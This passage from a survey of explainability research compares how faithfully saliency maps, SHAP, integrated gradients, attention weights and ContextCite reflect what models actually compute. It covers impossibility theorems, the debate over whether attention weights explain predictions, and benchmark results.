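Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is "incompletely specified", because readers can take the same marked words as different claims about the model. They show that eight existing measures differ in three choices: which altered inputs to try, which model responses count in the highlight's favour, and how to combine the results. On this view, conflicts between measures should be settled by asking what people will use the highlight for. Their study of credit notices found that the intended use settles some of these choices but not others.

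This is convincing for the four-input model, where every measurement is exact and the measures differ only in what they measure. But disagreement can also come from error. If a score falls because grey specks confuse the network, that is an error whatever the highlight is meant to show. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement value could be either part of what is being measured or a source of error, depending on the setting.

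In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) add that users must also choose which question the highlights should answer, a choice they rarely state. The same photograph can prompt "Why husky?", "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" or "Why dog?", and a wet nose might be a good answer only to the last. The researchers argue that existing measures concentrate on "Why husky?", and they propose four new ones for the other kinds of question.

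### Replacing pixels without visible damage

A recent proposal tries to keep the altered input close to a normal one. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, short for Adversarial Information Masking, first make an adversarial copy of the input. An algorithm changes every value slightly, within a fixed limit, in whatever direction increases the network's error. The researchers then transfer only the highlighted values from this copy to the original:

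x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · x_adv

M is 1 for highlighted values and 0 elsewhere. Values are removed in two orders, highest-ranked first and lowest-ranked first. If the map is faithful, accuracy should fall faster when the highest-ranked values go first. For a random ranking, the order should make no difference on average, so any gap between the two curves comes from the test itself. In experiments on images, sound and brain recordings, this gap was generally smaller with AIM than when removed values were replaced with zeros or with estimates from their neighbours.

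Hsieh and colleagues also checked whether the two orders ranked the explanation methods alike. AIM was the most consistent in 30 of 48 combinations of data and model, estimated values in 10, and zeros in 8. They caution that consistency doesn't rule out bias. The choice of replacement also changed which explanation method came out best. For images, a smoothed variant of Grad-CAM ranked first with AIM, and Grad-CAM itself ranked first with the other two. For the spatial patterns in brain recordings, SmoothGrad-Squared ranked first with AIM, and integrated gradients ranked first with the others.

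AIM avoids obvious damage but doesn't remove any evidence, since a goldfinch remains fully visible in the altered picture. It measures where small hostile changes most hurt the network's performance, which may not be where the evidence the network uses is located. Because the algorithm follows the network's gradients, it may also favour explanations based on gradients. Another solution is to train the original network on inputs with parts missing, as the developers of the language model Steerling-8B did.

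### Comparing methods on many measures

If no single measure is reliable, researchers can look for methods that do well on many. Klein, Lüth and colleagues, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), compared 17 methods on 20 measures of faithfulness, stability and simplicity. Their benchmark, LATEC, included 7,560 combinations and covered photographs, medical scans and three-dimensional shapes.

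On images, guided backpropagation ranked first on faithfulness correlation, which checks whether the attribution scores of random groups of pixels track the loss when those pixels are replaced, but last on ROAD. Across all methods on images, the faithfulness measures agreed on a method's rank significantly more than chance in only 44% of the tests. Klein and colleagues also found that neither VarGrad nor SmoothGrad substantially improved faithfulness. This contrasts with ROAR's results for VarGrad, but ROAR was not among their measures.

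Expected Gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines instead of using a single black image, did consistently well on faithfulness and stability. A newer comparison, *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026), also supports averaging over baselines. It tested 15 methods on nine measures, using three datasets and two kinds of classifier. Integrated gradients averaged over random-noise baselines came first on seven measures and second on the other two. Unlike a black baseline, a noise baseline also lets dark pixels get credit.

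The study mainly tested more elaborate methods, which use an image-generating model to build a curved path from the baseline to the photograph. When Kavak and Wachinger straightened those paths but kept the same endpoints, the results were as good or better. The generating model also produces a separate noise baseline for each photograph. When the researchers shuffled these baselines among the photographs, deletion scores improved in every setting. The evidence against the generating models is strong because each comparison changed only one thing. The overall ranking is less certain because two of the nine measures, deletion and insertion, still depend on how a network reacts to damaged pictures.

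## A theorem on what integrated gradients and SHAP cannot reveal

Integrated gradients and SHAP both satisfy completeness, which means their attribution scores add up to the model score minus its value at the baseline. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that, for methods of this kind, a user who has only the attribution scores can do no better than guess the answers to some common questions about how a model behaves near an input. This is true even if the software computes the scores exactly.

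### Two models, one attribution score

Suppose a model predicts a patient's chance of recovery, on some scale, from the dose t of a drug. The patient's dose is 1, and the baseline is no drug, or 0. Here are two models that a hospital might have:

f(t) = t

g(t) = 4t − 3t²

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the patient's dose. The dose is the only feature, so by completeness, integrated gradients and SHAP both give it an attribution score of 1 − 0 = 1 for either model.

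A doctor might read the positive attribution score as meaning that raising the dose would raise the model score. That is right for f, whose slope is +1 everywhere, but wrong for g, which has the same attribution score. The function g peaks at a dose of ⅔ and then falls, and its slope at a dose of 1 is 4 − 6 = −2. Raising the dose from 1 to 1.1 would increase f to 1.1 but reduce g to 0.77.

An attribution score of 0 can also mislead. The function 3t − 3t² is 0 at both doses, t = 0 and t = 1, so the dose gets a score of 0, even though the slope at the patient's dose is −3. Someone using the scores to check which features the model ignores would wrongly conclude that it ignores the dose.

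### Why no rule beats guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. For example, the first hypothesis might be that a small increase in a feature raises the model's score, and the second that it lowers the score. The user chooses between them by applying a rule, which may involve chance, to the attribution scores. The rule's specificity is its lowest probability of being right across all cases where the first hypothesis is true, and its sensitivity is the corresponding probability for the second.

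Someone who ignores the attribution scores and answers "lowers" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. These add up to 1. The theorem is that no rule based on the attribution scores can do better:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

The two drug models show why. Both have an attribution score of 1, so any rule based on the score must treat them alike. If the rule outputs "lowers" with probability p, it is right about g with probability p and about f with probability 1 − p.

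The general proof needs such a pair for every possible attribution score. To construct one, keep the model's behaviour near the input fixed and bend the function somewhere else until the total comes out right. A network with two ReLUs is enough:

(4/3) · ReLU(t) − (10/3) · ReLU(t − 0.9)

This function rises to 1.2 at a dose of 0.9 and then falls, reaching 1 at a dose of 1 with a slope of −2. Its two weights are 4/3 and −10/3, and changing them can produce any combination of attribution score and slope.

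With several features, the proof also needs linearity, which means that the attribution scores for a sum of models equal the sum of each model's scores. For a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, integrated gradients and SHAP with a single baseline b give feature i the score fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(bᵢ). Each function can therefore be changed near xᵢ without affecting the scores, as long as its values at xᵢ and bᵢ stay the same. As a result, two models that behave in opposite ways near the input can have identical attribution scores.

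The remaining assumption is that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain these bent functions. Neural networks easily meet it. The theorem covers questions about whether a model relies on a spurious feature and about recourse, which is what a person could change to get a better result.

The theorem is about attribution methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, as integrated gradients and SHAP do. Sarpong and Commey's summary, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once, is a different claim.

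### Trained networks, and asking the model directly

The theorem concerns the worst case, so attribution scores might still point the right way for most networks that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks, and found that integrated gradients and SHAP often did little better than random guessing.

The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients, because they don't satisfy completeness. They can correctly answer questions about small enough changes. For g, the gradient at the patient's dose is −2, which is what the doctor needed to know.

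Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on a question and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. For example, computing g(1.1) shows what g does at a dose of 1.1. Questions about a whole neighbourhood need many more evaluations, which take little compute for a small model of tabular data but could take a lot for a large language model.

*Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (2026) describes a direct test of this kind for models that predict whether bladder cancer will return. For each patient, the researchers changed one feature, such as the tumour's stage, to the next-worse value found in the data and held everything else fixed. They then checked whether the predicted risk fell, which it should not do when the disease gets worse. They repeated the test on 50 training splits to separate one-off errors from persistent ones. They reported the direction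 of SHAP values separately, because Shapley values don't reliably show which way a feature pushed the prediction.

A direct test shows what the model would output, which may differ from what would happen to the patient. If g models the drug's effect poorly, g(1.1) is a poor forecast of the patient's response.

The attribution scores correctly measure what they are defined to measure. For both f and g, the model score is 1 higher at the patient's dose than at no dose, which matches the dose's attribution score of 1.

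### Every method has its own neighbourhood

A second theorem also covers LIME and the plain gradient. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight methods all fit a simple model g* to the network f around the input x:

g* = the g that minimizes the average of ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) over ξ

Here ξ is a random change to the input, ℓ measures the error, and g ranges over linear models. LIME and KernelSHAP switch features off and compare outputs. SmoothGrad adds noise and compares slopes, and the plain gradient is the limit as the noise approaches zero. Integrated gradients compares slopes while scaling the whole input between zero and its full value. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM do not fit this scheme.

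The curved drug model shows what this means in practice. The plain gradient and integrated gradients each correspond to a straight line through the patient's point:

| Dose | Model score g | Line with the plain gradient's slope, −2 | Line with the integrated gradients slope, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.17 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.77 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The first line is accurate for small changes but useless for predicting what happens without the drug. The second is exact at the baseline but slopes the wrong way near the patient's dose.

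Han and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable, a result they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve over all inputs. However well a surrogate fits in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. This is because no simple model can keep its error below d everywhere, so the surrogate's error must reach d at some input, and therefore in any neighbourhood that contains that input. If the network is itself a simple model, d is 0 and the trade-off disappears.

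The result also bears on the conflicting faithfulness measures in the previous section. Han and colleagues trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country, and altered the features that each method ranked lowest. If a method ranks features well, this should leave the prediction almost unchanged. When they replaced the features with zeros, LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients did best, but when they added random noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. Each test favoured the methods that use the same kind of change to compute their rankings.

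They suggest choosing between methods by checking which ones recover a linear model's weights exactly. For continuous features, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient return the weights w, while LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients return each weight times the feature's value. This seems a weak reason to prefer the first group, because the user knows the feature's value and can divide by it unless it is zero. The test also doesn't show which neighbourhood matters to the user. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) extends the same framework to a broader account of attribution.

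### How simple does the model have to be?

Neither theorem rules out informative explanations of simple models, and later work has tried to find how simple a model must be. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, start from what the user already knows, such as that the model is a decision tree. Learning its prediction for one input rules out the trees that give a different prediction. They call an explanation informative if it rules out more trees, in a way that could show up in the model's predictions for a random sample of other inputs.

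| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | All differentiable functions, even if their slopes are bounded | Functions whose slopes are bounded and cannot change too fast |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |

If a function is known to be linear, one prediction and the gradient determine the whole function. But if it might also have tiny wiggles, too small to matter for any prediction, a wiggle at the input can give the gradient any value, so the user learns nothing from it. The same negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so adding more doesn't help.

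This standard is strict because it requires the user to be able to rule models out with certainty. Training doesn't pick a tree or network at random from all those the class allows, so an explanation could be good evidence without meeting the standard. Günther and colleagues leave that possibility to future work and accept that explanations remain useful for exploring data or debugging code. The standard is lenient in another respect, since the user only has to learn about a tiny region around the input.

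In response to the impossibility results, Enouen and Liu (2025) prove in *InstaSHAP* that SHAP succeeds exactly when the features don't interact. Yet f and g have no interactions, since each has only one feature. Günther and colleagues also prove that SHAP is uninformative even for sums of one-feature trees if the trees can be arbitrarily deep. These results are compatible because they concern different questions. Without interactions, SHAP gives the exact difference between each feature's contribution at the input and its average contribution. It doesn't give the shape of the function around that input, which is what the doctor needed.

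As a practical check, Enouen and Liu also propose training an additive model, which sums a separate function of each feature, on the same data as the network. If it is as accurate as the network, SHAP can generally be trusted on that data. On a bird classification task, the additive model was far less accurate. The check can fail, because their theorems show that SHAP can obscure even an additive model when features are correlated. If the additive model matches the network, a user could plot the additive model's functions and read the slopes from them directly.

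Correlated features cause problems for attribution even in very simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as a result about complex models and presents a more pessimistic result, that a single group of correlated features is enough to make ordinary attribution fail. This contrast is overstated, since g is only a quadratic. The paper's remedy is to score groups of features together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers equally good models that rank two correlated features in opposite orders. No single ranking can put every pair of features in order, stay the same across these models and be faithful to each of them. The core proof takes four lines, and the proof checker Lean has verified it. Averaging over many models is one way to avoid the problem, but the result no longer describes any one of them.

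Attribution scores can't answer every question, even when the model is linear. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients assign importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help a model cancel noise in other features. The 12 uninformative numbers in the ROAR experiment on artificial data played this role. The scores correctly reflect the model's use of such a variable, but a scientist who takes them as evidence that the variable is linked to the disease will be wrong.

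Some researchers would change the conditions instead. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) keeps linearity but rejects completeness as too restrictive. It defines explanations for functions that equal 1 inside a region and 0 outside, then adds these up to explain other models. Dropping completeness removes one of the theorem's assumptions but doesn't by itself make the scores informative, since a method that gave every feature a score of 0 would also violate completeness.

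Another response is to keep the familiar methods and add the information needed to interpret their results. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, point out that explanations often don't mean what people expect, so interpreting them correctly takes expert knowledge. They want providers to issue each explanation with a card that states how stable the explanation is and which conclusions it supports. One sample card is for a person refused a loan by a decision tree trained on German credit data. It advises the applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks, and adds that saving more won't hurt. It also says that the advice holds only as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and that a new job could change the decision.

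## Attention weights as explanations of text classifiers

Many text classifiers compute an attention weight for each word. These weights seem suitable for highlighting evidence because they are part of the model's own calculation and need no post-hoc method. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that such highlights can mislead. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the evidence didn't rule out attention as an explanation, though the two papers agreed on more than their titles suggest.

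### Three words and three weights

A typical classifier of that time had three stages. An encoder turned each word into a vector (a list of numbers), hₜ. An attention layer gave each vector a score sₜ and converted the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

αₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The last layer then computed the model score from the weighted sum of the vectors, Σₜ αₜhₜ.

Suppose the text is "utterly dull film" and the weights are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Shading the words by weight mainly highlights "dull", which seems a sensible reason to call the review negative. But the score also depends on the vectors hₜ. If the last layer is linear, the score is Σₜ αₜcₜ, where cₜ is the score hₜ would get by itself. The table shows three possible sets of values for c.

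| Vectors | utterly | dull | film | Score for "negative" | Score with all the weight on "utterly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Uneven | 2 | 1 | 24 | 3.5 | 2 |

With separate vectors, the highlight is right because the whole score comes from "dull". With mixed vectors, the weights make no difference because the encoder has spread the same information over all three positions. Encoders are designed to mix information because a word's meaning depends on its context. With uneven vectors, "film" supplies 2.4 of the 3.5 points even though it has the smallest weight.

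### Comparing and replacing the weights

Jain and Wallace mainly tested classifiers with recurrent encoders, which read text word by word in both directions and can carry information from any word to any position. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, finding diagnoses in hospital records and answering questions about a passage.

They first compared the ranking of words by attention weight with rankings by gradient and by leave-one-out ablation, which removes one word at a time. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Ranges in the table cover the two classes.

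| Task | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder | Gradient, no mixing of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

As with LIME and SHAP, disagreement alone doesn't show that the weights are wrong. According to Chaszczewicz, *Order in the Court* (2021) objects that such a comparison assumes the other method is nearly ideal. Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as the truth either, but they point out that those two generally agreed better with each other than with attention. The last column is more informative, because agreement was much higher when the encoder processed each word separately. This suggests that mixing information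 between words caused much of the disagreement.

Jain and Wallace next kept each text's vectors fixed and changed only the weights. When they shuffled the weights 100 times for each text, the prediction often barely moved. They also used an algorithm to search for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for questions. In one film review, the classifier gave most weight to "waste" and put the probability that the review was positive at 0.01. The search found weights that emphasized "was" instead, and the probability was still 0.01. They concluded that highlighting "waste" as the reason would be misleading.

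However, different weights did change the prediction for patients whom the classifier labeled diabetic, probably because a few words in the record are enough to reveal the diagnosis.

### Setting weights to zero

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran a more direct test by setting some of the attention weights to zero, rescaling the rest to add up to 1, and recording whether a classifier's answer changed. The classifiers sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics, and reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp by rating.

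Removing the largest weight nearly always affected the output more than removing a random one, but the effect was usually small. In classifiers that weighted the sentences of a text, neither removal changed the answer for 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset. Redundant evidence may explain some of this, since several sentences in a question about sports can each reveal the topic.

Serrano and Smith removed attention weights one after another until the classifier's answer changed. A good ranking of the weights should need few removals. They compared ranking the weights by size with ranking them by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight. For every model with an encoder, ranking by gradient changed the answer sooner at least 1.6 times as often as ranking by size did. In many cases, the answer stayed the same after they removed all the large weights and changed only after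 they removed many tiny ones too.

How much the encoder mixed the words together mattered here too. When it combined each word only with its near neighbours, the answer changed after far fewer removals. Without an encoder, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order, or better. Serrano and Smith call attention a noisy predictor of importance. Their result concerns the vectors that enter the attention layer, so the link between the weights and the original words is even weaker.

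### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the comparison with gradients and leave-one-out scores convincing, but not the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any one model would produce them. A 179-word review has 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve, so the search's success is unsurprising.

They first checked whether the classifiers needed attention at all by retraining them with equal weights for all words and comparing F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. For diabetes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706, but for the two news tasks it fell by less than 0.01. They dropped both news tasks, commenting that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

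They also trained eight classifiers that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much these values alone change the weights. The weights were quite stable on short film-review sentences (the SST dataset). They varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for these patients less striking.

The most important experiment trained a whole new classifier, the adversary, to imitate the original's predictions while using different weights. For each text it minimized

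(difference in predictions) − λ · (difference in weights)

where λ sets how much the second term counts. The adversary succeeded. Its weights differed from the original's by 0.41 to 0.51 on average, on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69, and its F1 was within 0.01 of the original's on all four remaining tasks. Separate searches for each text had found more extreme weights, so the earlier experiment exaggerated how easy the weights are to change.

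Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter froze various sets of weights and used them to guide a simpler model that processes each word separately. The adversary in this test had a higher λ, so its weights were more extreme for most tasks.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
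| Original classifier | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the best guide on three tasks and almost tied for best on anemia, so they contain information about which words matter for the task. But like ROAR, the test measures how informative the marked words are to a different model, not whether the weights are faithful to the classifier. An adversary could move the information from "dull" into the vector for "film" and put its weight there. That weight would correctly show which vector the adversary used, but it would be useless to a model that reads "film" by itself.

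### Does a second set of weights refute the first?

Whether attention weights explain a classifier's answer depends on what the highlighted words are meant to show. If the classifier gives the same answer when the weight is moved from "waste" to "was", the answer didn't depend on the weight on "waste". But that weight may still have been enough to produce the answer. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that if attention only has to show a sufficient reason, the alternative weights their search finds may be other valid explanations.

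The experiment also can't show that the word "waste" was unimportant. The encoder may have carried information from "waste" into the vector at "was", in which case the classifier relied on "waste" under both sets of weights. Testing this requires removing "waste" from the text before the encoder reads it.

A separately trained adversary is weaker evidence against the original weights, because two classifiers can reach the same answer from different words, and each one's weights can be faithful to its own calculation. The adversary does show that accurate predictions don't guarantee a particular set of weights, so a classifier's accuracy doesn't establish that its highlights are right.

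Much of the dispute was about the word "explanation". Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful explanation, one that identifies the words responsible for the output, and they expected it to be more or less unique. Wiegreffe and Pinter described attention as *an* explanation rather than *the* explanation, and argued that a plausible one is enough for some purposes. They largely agreed with their opponents about faithfulness, writing that the adversaries should concern anyone who looks to attention for the one true account of a model. A user who wants to catch a classifier's mistakes needs a faithful explanation, and Serrano and Smith's removal experiments are the best evidence that attention weights are an unreliable guide. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites later work arguing that whether attention explains a model's output depends heavily on the language task.

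### Attention in transformers

These experiments mostly used one attention layer on top of a recurrent encoder. Transformers have many layers, each with several attention heads that compute their own weights for every pair of tokens. The standard version of BERT, a widely used text transformer, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so there is no single set of weights to display.

In the three-word example with uneven vectors, the weights 0.89, 0.04 and 0.07 also give a score of 3.5. Three weights have to meet only two conditions, adding up to 1 and producing the right score, so one of them can vary freely. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. The output of a BERT head consists of 64 numbers, so for any text of more than 65 tokens, infinitely many sets of weights normally give exactly the same output. They propose subtracting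 the part of the weights that has no effect. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds that uniqueness depends strongly on the size of the key vectors, which a head uses to compute its weights. This resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection, since an alternative set of weights means less if the model could never produce it.

Attention weights can also mislead because the vectors they multiply differ in length. BERT gives large weights to punctuation and to the marker that separates two passages, which had puzzled earlier researchers. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) multiplied each weight by the length of its vector. They found that the vectors at these positions are short, so they contribute little. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69.

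Attention weights can also fail to distinguish a language model's successes from its failures. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a model instructed not to use a certain word. When the model used the word anyway, 0.011 of its attention was on the word's mention in the instruction, compared with 0.012 when it obeyed. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These are averages over heads, so a difference in a few heads could have gone unnoticed.

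### Combining the layers

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout, which traces the weights back to the input. It averages the heads in each layer into one matrix A, replaces A with ½A + ½I to account for skip connections, and multiplies the matrices of all the layers. If the final position takes 0.3 from "film" in the second layer, and "film" took 0.4 from "dull" in the first, that path adds 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 to the score for "dull", which is the sum over all such paths.

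On a small transformer that predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural, the last layer's raw attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the results of ablating single words, compared with 0.71 for rollout. But on a transformer trained to judge film reviews, the correlation with gradients was only 0.09 for the raw weights and 0.13 for rollout. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in models that attend only to earlier tokens, as most chatbots do, rollout favours the first tokens unless users correct for it.

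Rollout ignores the vectors, and it gives the same map whichever answer the user asks about. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "dog" is also the map for "cat". Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, therefore replaced the matrix for each layer with

I + average over heads of max(0, ∇A × R)

Here ∇A is the slope of the chosen class's score with respect to each attention weight, and R is the weight's relevance, which their version of LRP passes back from the output. Multiplying the new matrices together gives a different map for each class.

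On a vision transformer, they ran a deletion test that averaged accuracy instead of the model score. Average accuracy was 24.0% for raw attention, 20.1% for rollout and 17.0% for their method (lower is better). In another test, BERT classified film reviews, and their method came closer than the alternatives to matching the passages that people had marked as reasons. This tests only plausibility, since BERT may have relied on other words.

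### Tests from 2025 and 2026

A later method, AttnLRP, also passes relevance back through the attention weights, and it has done well in recent tests. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 failures of language models on tasks such as mathematics and coding. Changing the tokens that AttnLRP ranked highest fixed all 60 failures and took an average of 1.7 tokens. Using the plain gradient to rank tokens fixed 96.7% and took an average of 3.7. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tested transformers that read gene activity. On two of its three comparisons, rollout had faithfulness scores of 0.017 and −0.002, while LRP with the AttnLRP rule had scores of 1.283 and 0.945.

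AttnLRP has a weakness of its own. When two numbers are multiplied, it gives each half of the relevance, so its scores depend on the order of multiplication. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, show this with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24:

- Computed as (2 × 3) × 4, the product gives the three numbers scores of 6, 6 and 12.
- Computed as 2 × (3 × 4), it gives them 12, 6 and 6.

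Setting any one of the numbers to zero removes all 24 points, no matter how the computer groups the numbers. On BERT, You et al. found that CP-LRP, an older version that treats the attention weights as constants and passes relevance only through the vectors, matched leave-one-out scores better than AttnLRP. AttnLRP had done better on insertion and deletion, so the choice between them again depends on the measure.

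The newest image transformers are also difficult to explain with existing methods. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared 13 methods but could apply rollout and AttnLRP only to the plain ViT-B/16, because these two methods have no rules for the kinds of attention the other models use. *HiLRP* (2026) tested 14 methods on 10 architectures and found no earlier method that was reliable on every family of vision transformer. It also reports that faithfulness correlation, a popular measure, was indistinguishable from noise in every case where it was defined.

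*Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026) improves on a later method by Chefer and colleagues by adding information about which learned features are active in each patch of the image. The gains were 9.7% to 43.0% on faithfulness correlation, 10.5% to 34.8% on SaCo, and only 1.8% to 10.8% on a test that removes pixels in order of rank. If *HiLRP* is right, the gain on faithfulness correlation is the least trustworthy of the three, though it is the largest.

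## Tracing a chatbot's statement to its sources: ContextCite

Chatbots often answer questions using documents, such as web pages they have just retrieved, and attach citations to their statements. These citations are also a kind of highlight. A reader can take a citation to mean that the source supports the statement, or that the source caused the model to make it.

The text that causes a chatbot's statement isn't always the text that supports it. If an article reports a loss of £2 million and the chatbot writes that the company made a profit of £2 million, the sentence about the loss caused the statement but doesn't support it. If the chatbot writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany, which it had already learned in training, an article containing that fact supports the statement but may not have caused it.

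Most citation methods look for text that supports a chatbot's statement, as Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) point out in *ContextCite*. Developers train or prompt a model to write citations, and evaluators check whether the cited text implies the statement. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) still describe this check as standard. ContextCite instead looks for the text that caused the model to make the statement. It needs no special training and works on any language model whose word probabilities are available.

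### From 98 sentences to two

Like LIME, ContextCite fits a surrogate model to the results of many ablations. The parts of the input are sources, usually the sentences of the documents:

1. Make random ablations of the documents, each of which keeps every sentence with probability ½.
2. For each ablation, compute the probability p that the model would give its original response, word for word. The model doesn't write a new response.
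3. Convert p to a logit, log(p / (1 − p)).
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from which sentences are present. Its weights are the attribution scores.

The third step is there because a linear model can predict values below 0 or above 1, which are possible for logits but not for probabilities.

The fit in the fourth step minimizes

average over j of (yⱼ − b − Σᵢ wᵢvᵢⱼ)² + λ · Σᵢ |wᵢ|

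Here yⱼ is the logit for ablation j, and vᵢⱼ is 1 if that ablation keeps sentence i and 0 if not. The wᵢ are the weights and b is a constant. The last term, the LASSO penalty, pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. Unlike LIME, ContextCite gives every ablation the same importance, no matter how many sentences it removes.

In one example, Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite used 32 ablations, too few for an ordinary linear fit with 99 unknowns. The penalty makes a fit possible as long as only a few sentences matter, because the number of ablations needed then grows very slowly with the length of the text. Here, two sentences accounted for most of the response. The measured logits fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two sentences were present, and the effect of removing both was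 about the sum of the effects of removing each one.

The 32 ablations take about 32 times as much compute as generating the response, although they can run in parallel and the same runs serve every statement in the response. To explain one statement, ContextCite computes the probability of that statement alone, given the documents and the response so far. It can therefore miss a source that influenced the statement through an earlier sentence. If a chatbot writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first, which stays in place during the ablations, so ContextCite may not attribute the age to the source for the year of birth.

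Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a text in which John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

### Testing the scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two measures. The top-k log-probability drop removes the k sources with the highest scores:

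drop = log p(response | all sources) − log p(response | all but the top k)

If the probability of the response falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the drop is log 4, or about 1.4. A larger drop is better.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well the sources' scores predict the response's probability under random ablations. It adds up the scores of the sources that each ablation keeps, then computes the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the response. Suppose sentences A, B and C have scores of 3, 1 and 0. The sums predict that the response is most likely with A and B, less likely with A alone, and least likely with B and C. If the actual probabilities come in that order, the LDS is 1.

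On questions and news summaries, ContextCite with 32 ablations matched or beat four other methods: removing one sentence at a time, gradients, text similarity, and attention weights averaged over all heads. Averaged attention came close to ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did badly for Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared ContextCite with three other methods. AttriBoT approximates the effect of removing one source at a time. TracLLM repeatedly splits the documents in half and searches the more influential parts. TokenShapley compares the model's internal vectors for the response with those for the documents. The table shows the LDS for Llama-3-8B.

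| Method | Questions about one article | Questions across several documents | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| AttriBoT | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| TracLLM | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| TokenShapley | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

ContextCite also had the highest LDS on these tasks for two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. But the LDS favors ContextCite because it tests how well a method predicts the effects of random ablations, which ContextCite's weights are fitted to do. When Trinh and colleagues removed only the top source, ContextCite caused the largest drop for Llama-3-8B, and AttriBoT caused the largest drop for both Qwen models.

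### Checking, pruning and catching attacks

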